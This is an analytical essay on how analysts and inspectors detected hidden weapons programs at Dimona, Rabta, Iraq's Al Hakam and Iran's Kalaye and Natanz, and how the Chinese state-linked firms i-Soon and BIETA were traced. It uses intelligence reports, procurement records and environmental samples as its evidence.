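On 2 December 1960 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which brought together the nuclear analysts of the US agencies, reported that the Israeli project included a "plutonium separation plant", but did not explain how it knew. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes this as the only known American intelligence report to say so this plainly.

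Six days later the intelligence agencies issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 100-8-60. They allowed that the complex might be for research, electricity, plutonium or some combination, but judged that weapons were at least one major purpose, relying heavily on the secrecy and the remote location. They expected Israel to produce some weapons-grade plutonium in 1963 or 1964, possibly as early as 1962. The CIA still withholds parts of the estimate, including the material on plutonium separation.

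Eisenhower's advisers disagreed at a meeting on 19 December about whether the site had a separation plant. George Kistiakowsky, his science adviser, said it was unclear. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, said his people believed it did, and that it would make no sense for Israel to do only part of the job. McCone was right about the plant, but his argument assumed that Israel was building a bomb.

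According to *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025), every American estimate from 1961 until at least 1967 left out the finding and treated a separation plant as something Israel had yet to decide on. Cohen and Burr suggest that only a few people may have known of the committee's conclusion. The committee also gave no reasons, which probably contributed, because an analyst who wanted to defend the finding against a skeptic had nothing to cite. Photographs would not have shown the plant, which Israel finished by 1965 and built mostly underground. Glaser and Miller (2011), relying on Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, give it two floors above ground and six below.

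### Where the clues went

Eisenhower's intelligence board ordered an inquiry into why the agencies had found Dimona so late. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee's *Postmortem* (1961) blamed poor communication and analysis rather than a lack of evidence. The committee thought the agencies could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year earlier. Most of the clues below come from that inquiry and related papers, and the October 1959 clue comes from Williams.

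| Date | Clue | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| April 1958 | Bergmann told the US embassy that Israel planned an "experimental reactor" | analysts assumed he meant Soreq; the State Department filed the report under general research |
| June 1959 | Norway's Foreign Ministry told a US atomic energy official about the heavy water | the memo stopped at the middle levels of two agencies until December 1960 |
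| mid-1959 | an intelligence report described the site in the Negev | analysts discounted it because other information in it was untrue |
| October 1959 | an Israeli official said the site was a military installation | the American who heard it apparently forgot |
| August 1960 | the embassy passed on word from an American contractor that the French were building a reactor near Beersheba | it took weeks to reach nuclear specialists; their questions went out in October as routine |

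Clerical accidents explain some of this, but two of the errors were in judgment. In 1958 the analysts linked Bergmann's remark to a reactor they already knew about, so they did not ask whether the details fitted. In 1959 they rejected a whole report because parts of it were false, although a source can easily be wrong about one thing and right about another.

The denials that Washington received were also narrower than they sounded. Bergmann truthfully described an older agreement with France that covered only the exchange of information, and did not mention the secret one from 1957. In November 1960 a French atomic energy official told an American that his agency was not helping Israel build a power reactor, and Dimona was not one. Cohen and Burr allow that he may not have known about the project, since France kept it secret even within his agency. The American had asked about a power reactor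 because that was the label in circulation. A truthful denial would have been harder if the question had covered French work on any reactor in Israel.

In March 1958 the State Department told its embassy to report on every part of Israel's nuclear work, and that instruction led to the conversation with Bergmann. After the disclosure, Israeli sources nevertheless told JTA that there had been no secret, because "no Government had asked about it".

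The committee's account does not mention photographs from the U-2 spy plane, and it may make senior officials look better than they should. Dino Brugioni, a former CIA photo analyst, said decades later that his office had marked the site as probably nuclear in 1958 and had shown the pictures to Eisenhower, who did not react. If so, part of the explanation is that the president preferred not to know. Cohen and Burr leave the question open, and Brugioni's memory alone cannot settle it because he had a stake in the story.

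America's allies did no better. British officials knew about the heavy water because Norway had bought it back from Britain to sell to Israel. Some of them wanted to tell Washington, but the British government did not do so. By September 1961 British analysts supposed that the Israeli program was partly military, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*. West Germany's foreign intelligence service was still reporting in 1985 that it had no proof of Israeli nuclear weapons.

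### Rabta

The comparison worked sooner at Libya's Rabta complex, in the desert southwest of Tripoli, and the evidence was easier to read. Libya called the plant Pharma 150 and said it would make medicines. The Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons* reports that US satellites revealed the construction site in the early 1980s and that firms from a dozen countries were building the plant, led by Germany's Imhausen-Chemie. The Reagan administration publicly called it a chemical weapons plant in the fall of 1988.

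Published accounts of Rabta differ on simple facts. They place it anywhere from 25 to 75 miles from Tripoli. NTI's *Libya Chemical Overview* gives 1998 as the plant's completion date, but American officials said in January 1989 that it was about to produce mustard gas, so the date may be an error for 1988.

A medicine factory needs customers, workers, suppliers and a way to pack what it makes, and it can be fairly small. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Gas Plant a Murky Task*, published in January 1989, reported what American officials and industry analysts had noticed instead:

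- Anti-aircraft missiles surrounded the plant. William Burns, who directed the US arms control agency, said that it would be "the most heavily defended pharmaceutical plant in the world".
- It stood far from anywhere and would be selling into an oversupplied market.
- It had Japanese metal-machining equipment that, according to US intelligence, was for making artillery shells or gas canisters. Foreign technicians who had worked there corroborated this.

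The complex also included a steel mill and a building for storing chemical munitions, as NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities* describes it.

The machining equipment was better evidence than the missiles, though the missiles were more quotable. A nervous government might defend any large factory, and many governments have built unprofitable ones, but a medicine factory has no reason to make artillery shells. In 1989, however, the missiles were public knowledge, while the claim about the machining equipment rested on intelligence that Washington would not release in detail.

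By 1989 chemical equipment had become less useful for identifying a weapons plant. Ten years earlier, tall ventilation stacks and large air filters had distinguished one in a photograph, but stricter environmental and safety rules had since given ordinary chemical plants the same features, along with corrosion-proof piping and sealed pumps. An official told the newspaper that analysts now had to judge many indicators together. One was the absence of drums and other packaging, which commercial products need and weapons plants tend to lack.

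According to a US Navy study that the Pentagon declassified on GulfLINK (1996), its archive of Gulf War records, most Western governments had come to accept the US view that Rabta was a chemical weapons plant. In 1991, a year after a fire there, Western diplomats were still reporting that Rabta was making chemical weapons. Libya agreed to give up its chemical weapons in December 2003.

### When a mismatch proves little

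Arguments from cost and markets assume that the owner wants a profit, but an oil state may want prestige, which can explain a project that is too big, too expensive or in the wrong place. The argument about Rabta's market would have been stronger if Libya's other factories had normally made commercial sense. American aircraft had bombed Libya in 1986, so the useful comparison for the missiles at Rabta was with the defenses at Libya's other large plants. The public accusations instead compared Rabta with drug factories elsewhere.

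Bad planning also leaves oddities behind, such as idle machines and oversized buildings, but they tend to be unrelated. At Rabta, the steel mill, the shell-making equipment and the munitions store fit together as parts of one production line, which bad planning would be unlikely to produce by chance. Three unrelated oddities should worry an analyst less.

Honest dual use is the hardest explanation to rule out. A power reactor makes plutonium whether or not anyone wants it, and a country that plans several reactors will train more engineers than its current program needs. McCone said on television in December 1960 that the reactor at Dimona did not necessarily mean a bomb. A false cover story does not prove a weapons purpose either, because an owner can have other reasons to lie. Ben-Gurion told Ambassador Reid that the secrecy protected foreign suppliers from the Arab boycott of companies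 that dealt with Israel. Reid took this seriously enough to suggest that Israel would need assurances about keeping the firms' names from inspectors. The boycott was real, and it explains why Israel kept quiet in public. It is a weaker explanation for misleading the American ambassador in private, though Ben-Gurion argued that the Americans told everybody everything.

The owner can also remove a mismatch after learning what people are looking at. In early January 1989, with Rabta in the news, American officials said Libya was already moving weapons-related equipment out of the plant.

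## Following purchases, money and company ownership

Records of a sale remain after the equipment has been moved out of a plant. The companies that supplied Rabta still had their order books, and the payments had come from bank accounts. Most such records are out of the suspect's reach, often in another country, and they usually date from before anyone thought the purchase would need explaining.

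### The customer on paper and the customer in fact

A purchase from abroad can involve three parties on the buying side. The stated end user is the organization that the paperwork lists as the user of the goods. An intermediary, often a trading company, places the order and pays. The real customer is whoever ends up with the goods. In an ordinary sale, the stated end user and the real customer are the same. A front company hides the real customer, either by claiming to be the end user or by ordering in the name of a believable end user.

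A purchase leaves records with several organizations, and a suspect institution can't easily alter the ones it doesn't hold. The supplier keeps the order, the specifications and the delivery address, and may also keep inquiries that never led to a sale. The exporting government has the license application and the end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what. The bank has a record of whose account paid, and a company registry lists a firm's owners, directors and address. An analyst looks for contradictions between these records.

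The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq before UNMOVIC, described several such disagreements in its April 1995 report, which the Security Council received as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Iraq had falsified the end-user certificate for a fermenter at Al Hakam, naming another site and organization as the user. Iraq also denied trying to order strains of anthrax bacteria suited to weapons, but the potential supplier confirmed the attempt. Another supplier told the inspectors about an order for an air filtration system for the Al Hakam laboratories, which Iraq also denied. When the inspectors asked for the building's ventilation plan, Iraq said it had lost that page.

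Spending totals can be useful even when nobody knows what the money bought. In August 1995 UNSCOM obtained procurement and financing records for Iraq's main chemical weapons complex. The records showed at least $100 million in purchases that Iraq had not declared, according to UNSCOM's October report, in a second United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Iraq had said that its list of purchases was complete. Checking the listed items one by one would not have exposed the gap.

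Suppliers don't always want to know who the real customer is. UNMOVIC counted more than 200 foreign suppliers that provided Iraq's weapons programs with critical goods and technology between the mid-1970s and 1990. It found that foreign companies saw the Iraqi government as a solid business partner with a very good line of credit.

### Thirty-nine tons of growth medium

Laboratories grow bacteria in a nutrient mixture called growth medium, and hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections. In 1988 Iraq's Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division imported nearly 39 tons. Iraq told UNSCOM that the medium was for the Health Ministry's hospital laboratories. In its April 1995 report, UNSCOM compared the purchase with what those laboratories needed.

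| | Hospital laboratories | The 1988 imports |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | less than 200 kg a year | nearly 39,000 kg |
| Packaging | 0.1–1 kg packs | 25–100 kg drums |
| Types | many | a few, without the ones hospitals used most |
| Buyer | the Health Ministry's own import division | a separate import division |

At 200 kilograms a year, the hospitals would have needed 195 years to use 39,000 kilograms. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four to five years, so the hospitals could have used at most about 1,000 kilograms, less than 3 percent, before the guarantee ran out. The packages were also too large for hospital use. Medium deteriorates quickly once opened, and even the smallest drum held enough to supply all the country's hospitals together for at least six weeks.

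The least reliable number here is the 200 kilograms. It came from Iraq, whose declarations were vague and kept changing, and it covered 1987 to 1994, when war and sanctions may have reduced what hospitals could use. But even if hospitals had needed ten times as much, Iraq would still have bought almost 20 years' supply of a product with a five-year guarantee.

Iraq called the purchase a one-time mistake. But UNSCOM had information that Iraq bought more growth medium in 1989 and 1990, and inspectors found additional supplies in large packages. The Health Ministry had also kept placing its usual small orders. It bought a few kilograms each of two kinds of medium only months after the other division had imported 2¼ tons of the same kinds, which makes little sense if the large shipment was for the ministry.

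UNSCOM found about 22 tons of the growth medium still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tons to hospitals in 1989. That amount would have lasted the hospitals 85 years. Iraq said rioters destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War, and that none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq did not try to replace the hospitals' losses, although it still had plenty of the same medium in good condition. It showed the inspectors delivery documents, and later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

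The medium was strong evidence that someone had planned to grow bacteria on a large scale, but it did not show where. Suspicion fell on Al Hakam, which dated from the same year as the big imports. UNSCOM found that its original design included costly protection against toxic or infectious material, which an animal feed plant does not need. For example, the animal house had filters on both incoming and outgoing air. Iraq said the filters kept disease from spreading among the animals, but UNSCOM thought they were better suited to a building for experiments with infected animals. Iraq also could not show any public announcement of the plant, though it now said Al Hakam was meant to be one of the largest single-cell protein plants in the world.

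The same import division had bought four filling machines and a spray dryer in 1989. Iraq said they were for a biopesticide project at Salman Pak, a site where it had declared only military biological research. It had not mentioned the project until UNSCOM confronted it with evidence of the purchase. The dryer could produce particles of a size suited to biological weapons but not to pesticides.

UNSCOM concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the equipment and materials for biological weapons and used some of them for that purpose, but it did not claim to have proved that Al Hakam made weapons. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted an offensive program that had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. It did so five weeks before Hussein Kamel, the general who had run its weapons programs, left the country, though popular accounts often credit him for the admission. His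 departure prompted Iraq to disclose much more, including that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

The accounting was probably not enough on its own to produce the July admission. Iraq wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, and a month earlier its deputy prime minister had offered to address the biological question if the prospects for lifting them looked good. Without sanctions, Iraq might not have made the admission even if the inspectors had found the same 17-ton gap.

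Iraq also learned from the published figures how much it had to explain. When inspectors reviewed its new draft declaration in July, they strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for agent production and medium use to account for the missing 17 tons. UNSCOM never managed a reliable balance, and in January 1999 it reported that there was "no firm basis for either side" of one (United Nations, 1999). The comparison with hospital use had discredited Iraq's explanation, but it could not establish how much agent Iraq had made.

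### Iran's universities, workshops and contractors

On 14 August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, held a press conference in Washington about two secret nuclear sites, Natanz and Arak. Its spokesman said that Iran was building them "under the guise of front companies" that were buying nuclear material and equipment (Gerami and Goldschmidt 2013, *The IAEA's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*). The group had an interest in accusing Iran's government, but claims about companies and construction sites are easier to check than claims about intentions, and both sites existed. Kalaye Electric, an Iranian company with an ordinary commercial name, later turned out to have centrifuge parts with traces of weapons-grade uranium on them.

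In another case, purchase records pointed to a military body, the Physics Research Centre, which Iran had founded in 1989 partly to give scientific advice to its Defense Ministry. The IAEA wanted to know about equipment that the center had bought or tried to buy. In January 2006 Iran said that some of it had been for a laboratory at a technical university, where the head of the center was also a professor. This account comes from an IAEA brief that the UN secretary-general passed to the Security Council (Annan 2006, *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General*).

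The IAEA was interested in balancing machines, mass spectrometers, magnets and equipment for handling fluorine, all of which appeared relevant to enrichment. A technical university could find a use for any of these, though a single laboratory would have less reason to need them all. The IAEA gave Iran a list of high-vacuum equipment that the center had bought, and the next day Iran showed inspectors some of it at a technical university. This fits Iran's account, but the equipment could have been moved there later, so its location is weak evidence of who first used it. The professor could have explained why he wanted the equipment, but Iran declined to let the IAEA interview him.

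The inspectors had also asked about high-strength aluminium that Iran had tried to buy in 2000. Iran said the aluminium was for building aircraft but that nobody had used it because of its specifications. Purchasing departments do make mistakes, but this explanation means that a buyer looking for aircraft metal ordered a kind unsuitable for aircraft.

Iran's attempt to buy magnets gave a better idea of the scale of its centrifuge program. Iran had told the IAEA that its work on the P2, an advanced Pakistani centrifuge design, was minor research, that a private company had made the few parts and that nothing had come from abroad. In June 2004 the IAEA contradicted all of this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Agency Details Iran's Ambitious Pursuit of Advanced Centrifuges*. It found that Iran had bought P2 parts on the black market, that a military workshop had made others, and that a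 private contractor working for the government had tried to buy 4,000 magnets for the machines.

Each P2 takes two magnets, so 4,000 would be enough for 2,000 centrifuges. According to a Western diplomat, the contractor also "dangled the prospect of buying tens of thousands of magnets". An order of 20,000 would equip 10,000 machines. Buyers may exaggerate future orders to get a supplier's attention or a lower price, so this prospect is weaker evidence than the actual request. But even the request was too large for the minor research Iran had described.

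The IAEA learned much less from the paperwork on Iran's dealings with the black-market network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist whose designs and components Iran had bought. Iran could produce only one handwritten page about an offer the network made in 1987. The offer covered a disassembled centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 machines and a full set of workshop equipment. Iran said the network had delivered only drawings and parts for one or two centrifuges, and that Iran had bought some of the other items directly from other suppliers. Iran had no documents on the meetings that led to its purchase of 500 sets of centrifuge parts in the mid-1990s.

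The inspectors could have asked the seller about a legal sale, but these sellers were smugglers. When the IAEA did get statements from key members of the smuggling network, their statements conflicted with Iran's. Iran also said that the network had given it an unrequested document related to making weapon components. If that is true, having the document does not show what Iran wanted to buy.

### i-Soon and BIETA

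A company can also work for a secret state program by selling it a service. In February 2024 an anonymous user posted more than 500 files from the Chinese company Anxun Information Technology, known as i-Soon, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The company's website had listed enterprise security, fraud prevention and blockchain forensics among its fields, according to SiliconANGLE's *Data leak reveals inner workings of Chinese state-linked hacking group* (2024). Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) reports that Sichuan's provincial government named it one of the top 30 information security companies in 2021.

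The i-Soon files included contracts, lists of targets and employees' chat logs. Recorded Future's *Attributing i-SOON* (2024) identified clients in the police, the intelligence services and the military, and victims in at least 22 countries. Statements by two employees to the Associated Press make it almost certain that the files were genuine. The company also sold defensive products and training, so its website described part of a real business. SiliconANGLE therefore went a little far in concluding that i-Soon was really a hacking group.

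Some of this was visible before the leak. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, researchers had noticed i-Soon when another Chengdu company, Chengdu 404, sued it over a software development contract. The lawsuit was an ordinary commercial dispute, but it showed that i-Soon did business with a company the US Justice Department had linked to a known hacking group. In October 2023 the research group Natto Thoughts had already described i-Soon as one of many contractors in Chengdu that helped the government with surveillance and hacking.

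Recorded Future also traced i-Soon's ownership. A partnership founded by i-Soon's chief executive held 6.45 percent of the company, shared an address with its Chengdu office and listed the finance manager's email address as a contact. One investor in the partnership had the same name as an online persona that Recorded Future had tied in 2022 to a password-stealing campaign. The name alone could have been a coincidence, but in 2011 i-Soon's website linked to only two outside sites, and one was that persona's blog.

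Nothing in these records suggests that i-Soon's private ownership was fake. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, said the leak showed that government demand for targets had created a competitive market of independent contractors. A registry search would have correctly identified i-Soon as a private company but would not have shown who its customers were.

The Beijing Institute of Electronics Technology and Application (BIETA) is a harder case because nobody has leaked its files. Thorne (2025), in *BIETA*, a report for Recorded Future, used public sources and others held by the company. He concluded that the institute was almost certainly affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. He also concluded that the ministry very likely led the institute, and that the institute was likely a front for the ministry's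 First Research Institute.

The main evidence comes from staff backgrounds. Thorne judged at least three of more than 20 current and former staff to be almost certainly or very likely ministry personnel. One BIETA researcher had headed the ministry's science and technology bureau. BIETA's director from 2008 to 2023 had the same name as a First Research Institute scientist who won a national award for young researchers in 2003. Thorne checked whether they could be the same man. The director graduated in 1984 and would have been about 39 in 2003, just under the award's usual age limit of 40.

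Other evidence also suggests a link between BIETA and the ministry. BIETA's address is beside or inside what is almost certainly the ministry's headquarters compound, and it trained students jointly with a university that the ministry runs. Thorne found 87 academic papers by BIETA staff, at least 40 of them about steganography, the practice of hiding information inside ordinary files. Steganography has civilian uses, such as invisible copyright marks, and so does most of BIETA's other work. An address or a research topic would prove little alone. The staff records make the rest hard to explain as coincidence, although readers cannot check the sources that Recorded Future keeps private.

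Thorne says he found no direct link between the ministry and CIII, a technology company that is BIETA's subsidiary and shares employees with it. His judgment that CIII is almost certainly affiliated with the ministry therefore depends entirely on his being right about BIETA. Neither organization is known to have done anything illegal.

CIII describes itself as an enterprise "owned by the whole people", a Chinese form of state ownership, and lists government and military clients alongside insurers and broadcasters. Outsiders could not easily tell which part of the state was behind BIETA. Checking whether it was private would not have shown this. Its managers' biographies were more useful, as they would have been at Biopreparat.

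### Where the records run out

Checking whether a purchase is too large for its stated use works only when a program buys a lot. If Iraq had bought 200 kilograms of growth medium in 1988, on top of what its hospitals normally used, an epidemic could have explained the increase. The request for 4,000 magnets stood out, but a request for ten would have fitted Iran's account of minor research. If a program needs little, or spreads its purchases over many ordinary buyers, each record can look normal. The analyst then needs the combined total, which no single supplier has.

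Goods that a program gets at home, like Al Hakam's fermenters, leave no new trace with foreign suppliers. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported that Iraq also researched making its own growth medium in the 1990s to get around sanctions. The group found no direct evidence that Iraq used this medium to grow anthrax after 1991.

UNSCOM focused its monitoring inside Iraq on techniques that Iraq had mastered, and planned to focus its import monitoring on things Iraq could not make. Its biological inspectors monitored 79 sites, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, whose equipment could serve a weapons program.

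Legitimate purchases can fail the same tests. Hansard (1998), the record of the British Parliament, lists export licenses for growth medium to Iraq from May 1997. Two covered 10 kilograms each for World Health Organization projects on tuberculosis and nutrition, and a third covered 1,670.7 kilograms for Iraqi hospital laboratories. At Iraq's declared rate of use, the third shipment was more than eight years' supply, longer than the guarantee on the medium Iraq had bought in 1988. The hospitals may have been restocking after years of shortage, or Iraq's figure for normal use may have been too low. The UN committee that oversaw the sanctions had approved the sale in advance, and UNSCOM could monitor what happened to the medium after it arrived.

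## Taking samples: Kalaye Electric and Natanz

Iran's purchases suggested that it had a centrifuge program, but purchase records could not show whether it had tested any machines with uranium. A centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that enriches uranium hexafluoride gas. Even a short test can leave uranium particles behind. In February 2003 the IAEA asked to look for such particles at Kalaye Electric, but Iran did not allow it until August.

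The fullest record of the case is a series of IAEA reports to the agency's governing board. The first was *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (June 2003), and the later reports have the same title.

### From Natanz to a workshop in Tehran

The National Council of Resistance of Iran named Natanz and Arak at its press conference on 14 August 2002. In September Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the IAEA, asked Iran's vice president whether Iran was building a large underground plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. They planned a visit for October. In December Washington publicly confirmed that Natanz had an enrichment plant (Kerr, *IAEA Report Highlights Inconsistencies in Iranian Statements About*). The visit did not take place until 21 and 22 February 2003.

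ElBaradei found two plants at Natanz. The smaller one would hold about 1,000 centrifuges, and Iran had already installed more than 100 of the casings. The larger one, still under construction, would hold more than 50,000.

Iran had not broken its safeguards agreement by building any of this. The rules then in force required Iran to describe a new facility to the IAEA at least 180 days before nuclear material entered it. The IAEA's board had asked in 1992 for much earlier notice, starting from the decision to build, but Iran accepted that only on 26 February 2003, four days after the visit. The safeguards rules did not cover heavy-water plants.

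During the visit IAEA officials also raised Kalaye Electric, a company belonging to Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, citing open sources that mentioned possible enrichment there. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* describes the site as a small complex northwest of Tehran that had been identified as a watch factory, but does not say by whom. Iran gave the IAEA an answer closer to the truth, admitting that the workshop had made centrifuge components but saying that nobody had used nuclear material there or anywhere else in the program, and that all the testing had been by simulation.

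Iran then gave way a little at a time:

- In March inspectors saw part of the workshop. Iranian officials kept one building closed, saying that it was for storage and that they had no keys.
- In May inspectors saw all of it but could not take samples.
- In June ElBaradei publicly asked for samples from "the particular location" of the allegations, which the Acronym Institute identified as Kalaye. Iran's nuclear chief refused on state television later that week, according to CBS News' *Iran Blocks Nuclear Watchdogs*.
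- In July Iran refused again.
- Between 9 and 12 August inspectors took their samples. They noticed that Iran had rebuilt much of the place since March. Iran said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory.
- On 16 September the IAEA told Iran that the samples contained particles of both highly enriched and low-enriched uranium, and that neither matched anything Iran had declared.

In early October Iranian officials told inspectors that all the centrifuges from Kalaye had been scrapped. They were actually in storage elsewhere in Tehran, and Iran presented them to inspectors at the end of the month. In November 2004 the IAEA concluded that between February and October 2003 Iran had moved equipment from Kalaye to Pars Trash, another subsidiary of its atomic energy organization, and had renovated part of the workshop to prevent detection. Iran said it had dismantled the test equipment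 at the end of 2002. If so, it began clearing out the workshop after the press conference but before the IAEA had asked about Kalaye.

### Nothing to declare

The IAEA conceded that a workshop making centrifuge parts is not a nuclear facility, so Iran had no duty to declare it. The agency based its request for samples on Iran's stated policy of transparency. Iran replied that such visits and samples were required only under an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that widens the IAEA's access. Iran had not signed one.

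Iran's legal argument for refusing the samples was circular. It depended on Kalaye being an ordinary workshop, which was true only if nobody had enriched uranium there, and the samples were the way to find out. After Iran admitted to tests, the IAEA judged that the equipment there had been suitable for pilot-scale enrichment, which made the workshop a facility that Iran should have declared. Still, the refusal alone was weak evidence against Iran, because a state with nothing to hide could have refused on the same legal grounds.

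Iran signed an Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003, after the samples had already done their work.

### What a wipe picks up

Inspectors take an environmental sample by wiping a surface with a clean cloth. Laboratories outside the country search the cloth for uranium particles and measure their isotopes. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, so a particle with a higher share comes from enriched material. Each particle keeps the composition of its batch, so one cloth can hold distinct traces of several batches.

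Cleaning a room may not remove the evidence, because the particles are small and numerous. Uranium hexafluoride that escapes reacts with moisture in the air and forms a fine dust. A milligram of this dust would contain more than 100 million grains if each were a thousandth of a millimetre across. Removing 99.9 percent of them would still leave more than 100,000, and a laboratory can learn something from a few. Dust also settles inside machinery, which owners tend to move rather than destroy because it is expensive.

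Rebuilding can still damage the evidence. In its August 2003 report, the IAEA warned that the changes at Kalaye might make the samples less accurate and limit what the agency could verify about earlier work there. Particles that survive a renovation prove that uranium was present, but they may not be a representative sample of what was there before.

The IAEA's timing was better at Natanz, where it took baseline samples at the pilot plant between March and June 2003. Its standard practice is to take these before nuclear material goes into a plant. Two weeks before Iran put uranium into the first centrifuge on 25 June, the IAEA told Iran about highly enriched uranium particles in the plant's chemical traps. Iran said that no nuclear material had yet entered the plant, so its declared work could not explain the particles.

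### How the first account came apart

The samples were only part of the evidence against Iran's claim that it had never tested a centrifuge with uranium. IAEA centrifuge experts visited in June and concluded that nobody could have reached the level they saw at Natanz using only published information and computer simulation. The Arms Control Association reported that a US State Department official had called Iran's explanation "extremely implausible".

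In 1991 Iran imported about 1,800 kilograms of natural uranium without reporting it, including 1,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride. When inspectors checked the gas cylinders in March 2003, they also found that 1.9 kilograms of the hexafluoride was missing. Iran blamed leaking valves, and later also summer temperatures of up to 55°C where the cylinders had been stored. The IAEA did not find this technically credible.

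In a letter of 21 October 2003, Iran dropped the claim and admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium hexafluoride at Kalaye between 1999 and 2002, and had used the missing 1.9 kilograms in those tests. It said it had enriched uranium to 1.2 percent at most. The IAEA later reported that Iran had fed uranium into as many as 19 machines in 2002.

It is hard to say how much the samples contributed to the letter. On 12 September the IAEA's board had given Iran until the end of October to cooperate fully, and the results from Kalaye reached Iran four days later. Either might have been enough to prompt the letter. Andrews and Chamberlain (2004) observe in *The IAEA and Iran* that every IAEA report since February 2003 had disclosed undeclared Iranian activities, so Iran also had reason to expect that more would come out.

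The uranium particles at Natanz had already forced Iran to admit that it had a secret foreign supplier, because the most innocent explanation for them was contamination from imported centrifuge parts. Iran gave that explanation in August. Until then it had described the program as entirely Iranian, begun in 1997 from published information. It now said that it had decided on the program in 1985 and received centrifuge drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987.

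### Where the enriched uranium came from

Power reactors generally use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is above 80 percent. If Iran had enriched uranium to no more than 1.2 percent, the highly enriched particles had to have come from somewhere else. The United States said Iran had made the material itself.

Iran's explanation could be tested, because the same mix of particles should have appeared on the imported parts. In the IAEA's report of February 2004 the match was poor:

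- Parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched uranium, while imported parts carried both kinds.
- The contamination at Kalaye differed from that at Natanz, although Iran gave the same source for both.
- Particles enriched to 36 percent came almost entirely from one room at Kalaye. The imported parts had only negligible traces of such uranium, and the IAEA thought the room had held more than trace quantities of it.

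The uranium enriched to 36 percent was the most awkward finding for Iran. The Los Angeles Times reported in June 2004 that it had also turned up elsewhere, including at Farayand Technique, a subsidiary of Kalaye. The IAEA's September 2004 report listed as an open question why these particles appeared mainly at three of the locations that had held imported parts and not at the others. Most of the highly enriched uranium at Kalaye and Natanz fitted Iran's account better, because the agency found that it matched particles on the imported parts reasonably well. The agency now considered it plausible that Iran had not made the material at either site.

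A better test of where the uranium came from required centrifuge parts from the supplier. In May 2005 another country gave the IAEA centrifuge components, and the agency's laboratory finished analyzing wipes from them in early August. The IAEA reported in September 2005 that the results "tend, on balance, to support" Iran's statement that most of the highly enriched uranium came from abroad. ElBaradei credited Pakistan's active cooperation in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*.

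The IAEA's finding covered most of the highly enriched particles. The Arms Control Association quoted the agency's caution that it could not reach "a definite conclusion" about the others or about the low-enriched ones, and in early 2006 the IAEA was still investigating both. Press reports went further than the IAEA had. Nuclear Engineering International, drawing on the *Washington Post*, described a definitive match with the Pakistani equipment. According to the Associated Press' *Tests Support Iran's Claims on Uranium* (2005), a spokesman for Iran's Foreign Ministry said the source of the contamination "was not related to Iran".

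The unresolved part matters because a program at Iran's stage would most plausibly have made low-enriched uranium itself. The American accusation had rested on the highly enriched particles, most of which turned out to be better evidence of Pakistan's enrichment than of Iran's. Iran had still enriched uranium in secret at Kalaye, as it admitted, but to a much lower level.

### Place, date and purpose

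A uranium particle on a wall shows that uranium, or something that had touched it, was once in the room, but not that anyone enriched uranium there. An official made this point in Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet*, saying that Iran had moved so much contaminated equipment around that inspectors expected to find contamination at new sites and learned little from it.

A trace can even fit a false story. Iran said that its missing uranium hexafluoride had leaked from small cylinders, and inspectors found particles of the compound in the building where it said this had happened. Iran then admitted that it had used the missing gas in centrifuges, so the leak no longer explained the particles. It next attributed them to a leaking bottle from a different batch, which the IAEA did not find technically plausible.

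Contaminated equipment can also preserve evidence from a site that has been demolished. Lewis (2012), in *Say "Landscape Architect" in Farsi*, describes Lavisan-Shian, the Defense Ministry site in Tehran where the Physics Research Centre had worked. Iran bulldozed it before the IAEA could visit and said the ministry had returned the land to the city after a dispute. The IAEA instead sampled vacuum equipment once stored there and found particles enriched to 36 and 54 percent. Iran again blamed the supplier. A diplomat quoted by Ynetnews called a finding linked to the site "no smoking gun". The nuclear analyst David Albright thought it was significant even if the contamination was the same as elsewhere, because it showed something had been going on there. On that view, the useful question was how a body advising the Defense Ministry came to have equipment with the same traces as the civilian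 centrifuge program.

Dating the material is harder still. Uranium decays so slowly that a tiny particle gives little indication of its age. Plutonium is easier to date, and the IAEA had some from Iran's reprocessing experiments, which Iran said had ended in 1993. Laboratory analysis suggested that the plutonium was younger than that. In April 2005 Iran explained that it had purified the solutions in 1995 and 1998. This could have been true, because purification removes the products of decay, so a laboratory measures the time since the last purification. But Iran gave this explanation only after the laboratory had contradicted its earlier account.

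The particles could not show what Iran wanted the centrifuges for. In November 2003, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence to date that the undeclared work was related to a weapons program, but that, after so much concealment, it would need time before it could call the program exclusively peaceful. These findings are compatible, because the lack of evidence so far did not establish that Iran had shown inspectors everything.

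### The exiles as a source

The National Council of Resistance of Iran was right about the two sites it named in August 2002. Gerami and Goldschmidt report that the council also accused Iran of secretly developing nuclear weapons. Neither site was enough to prove this much larger claim, because both had possible civilian uses.

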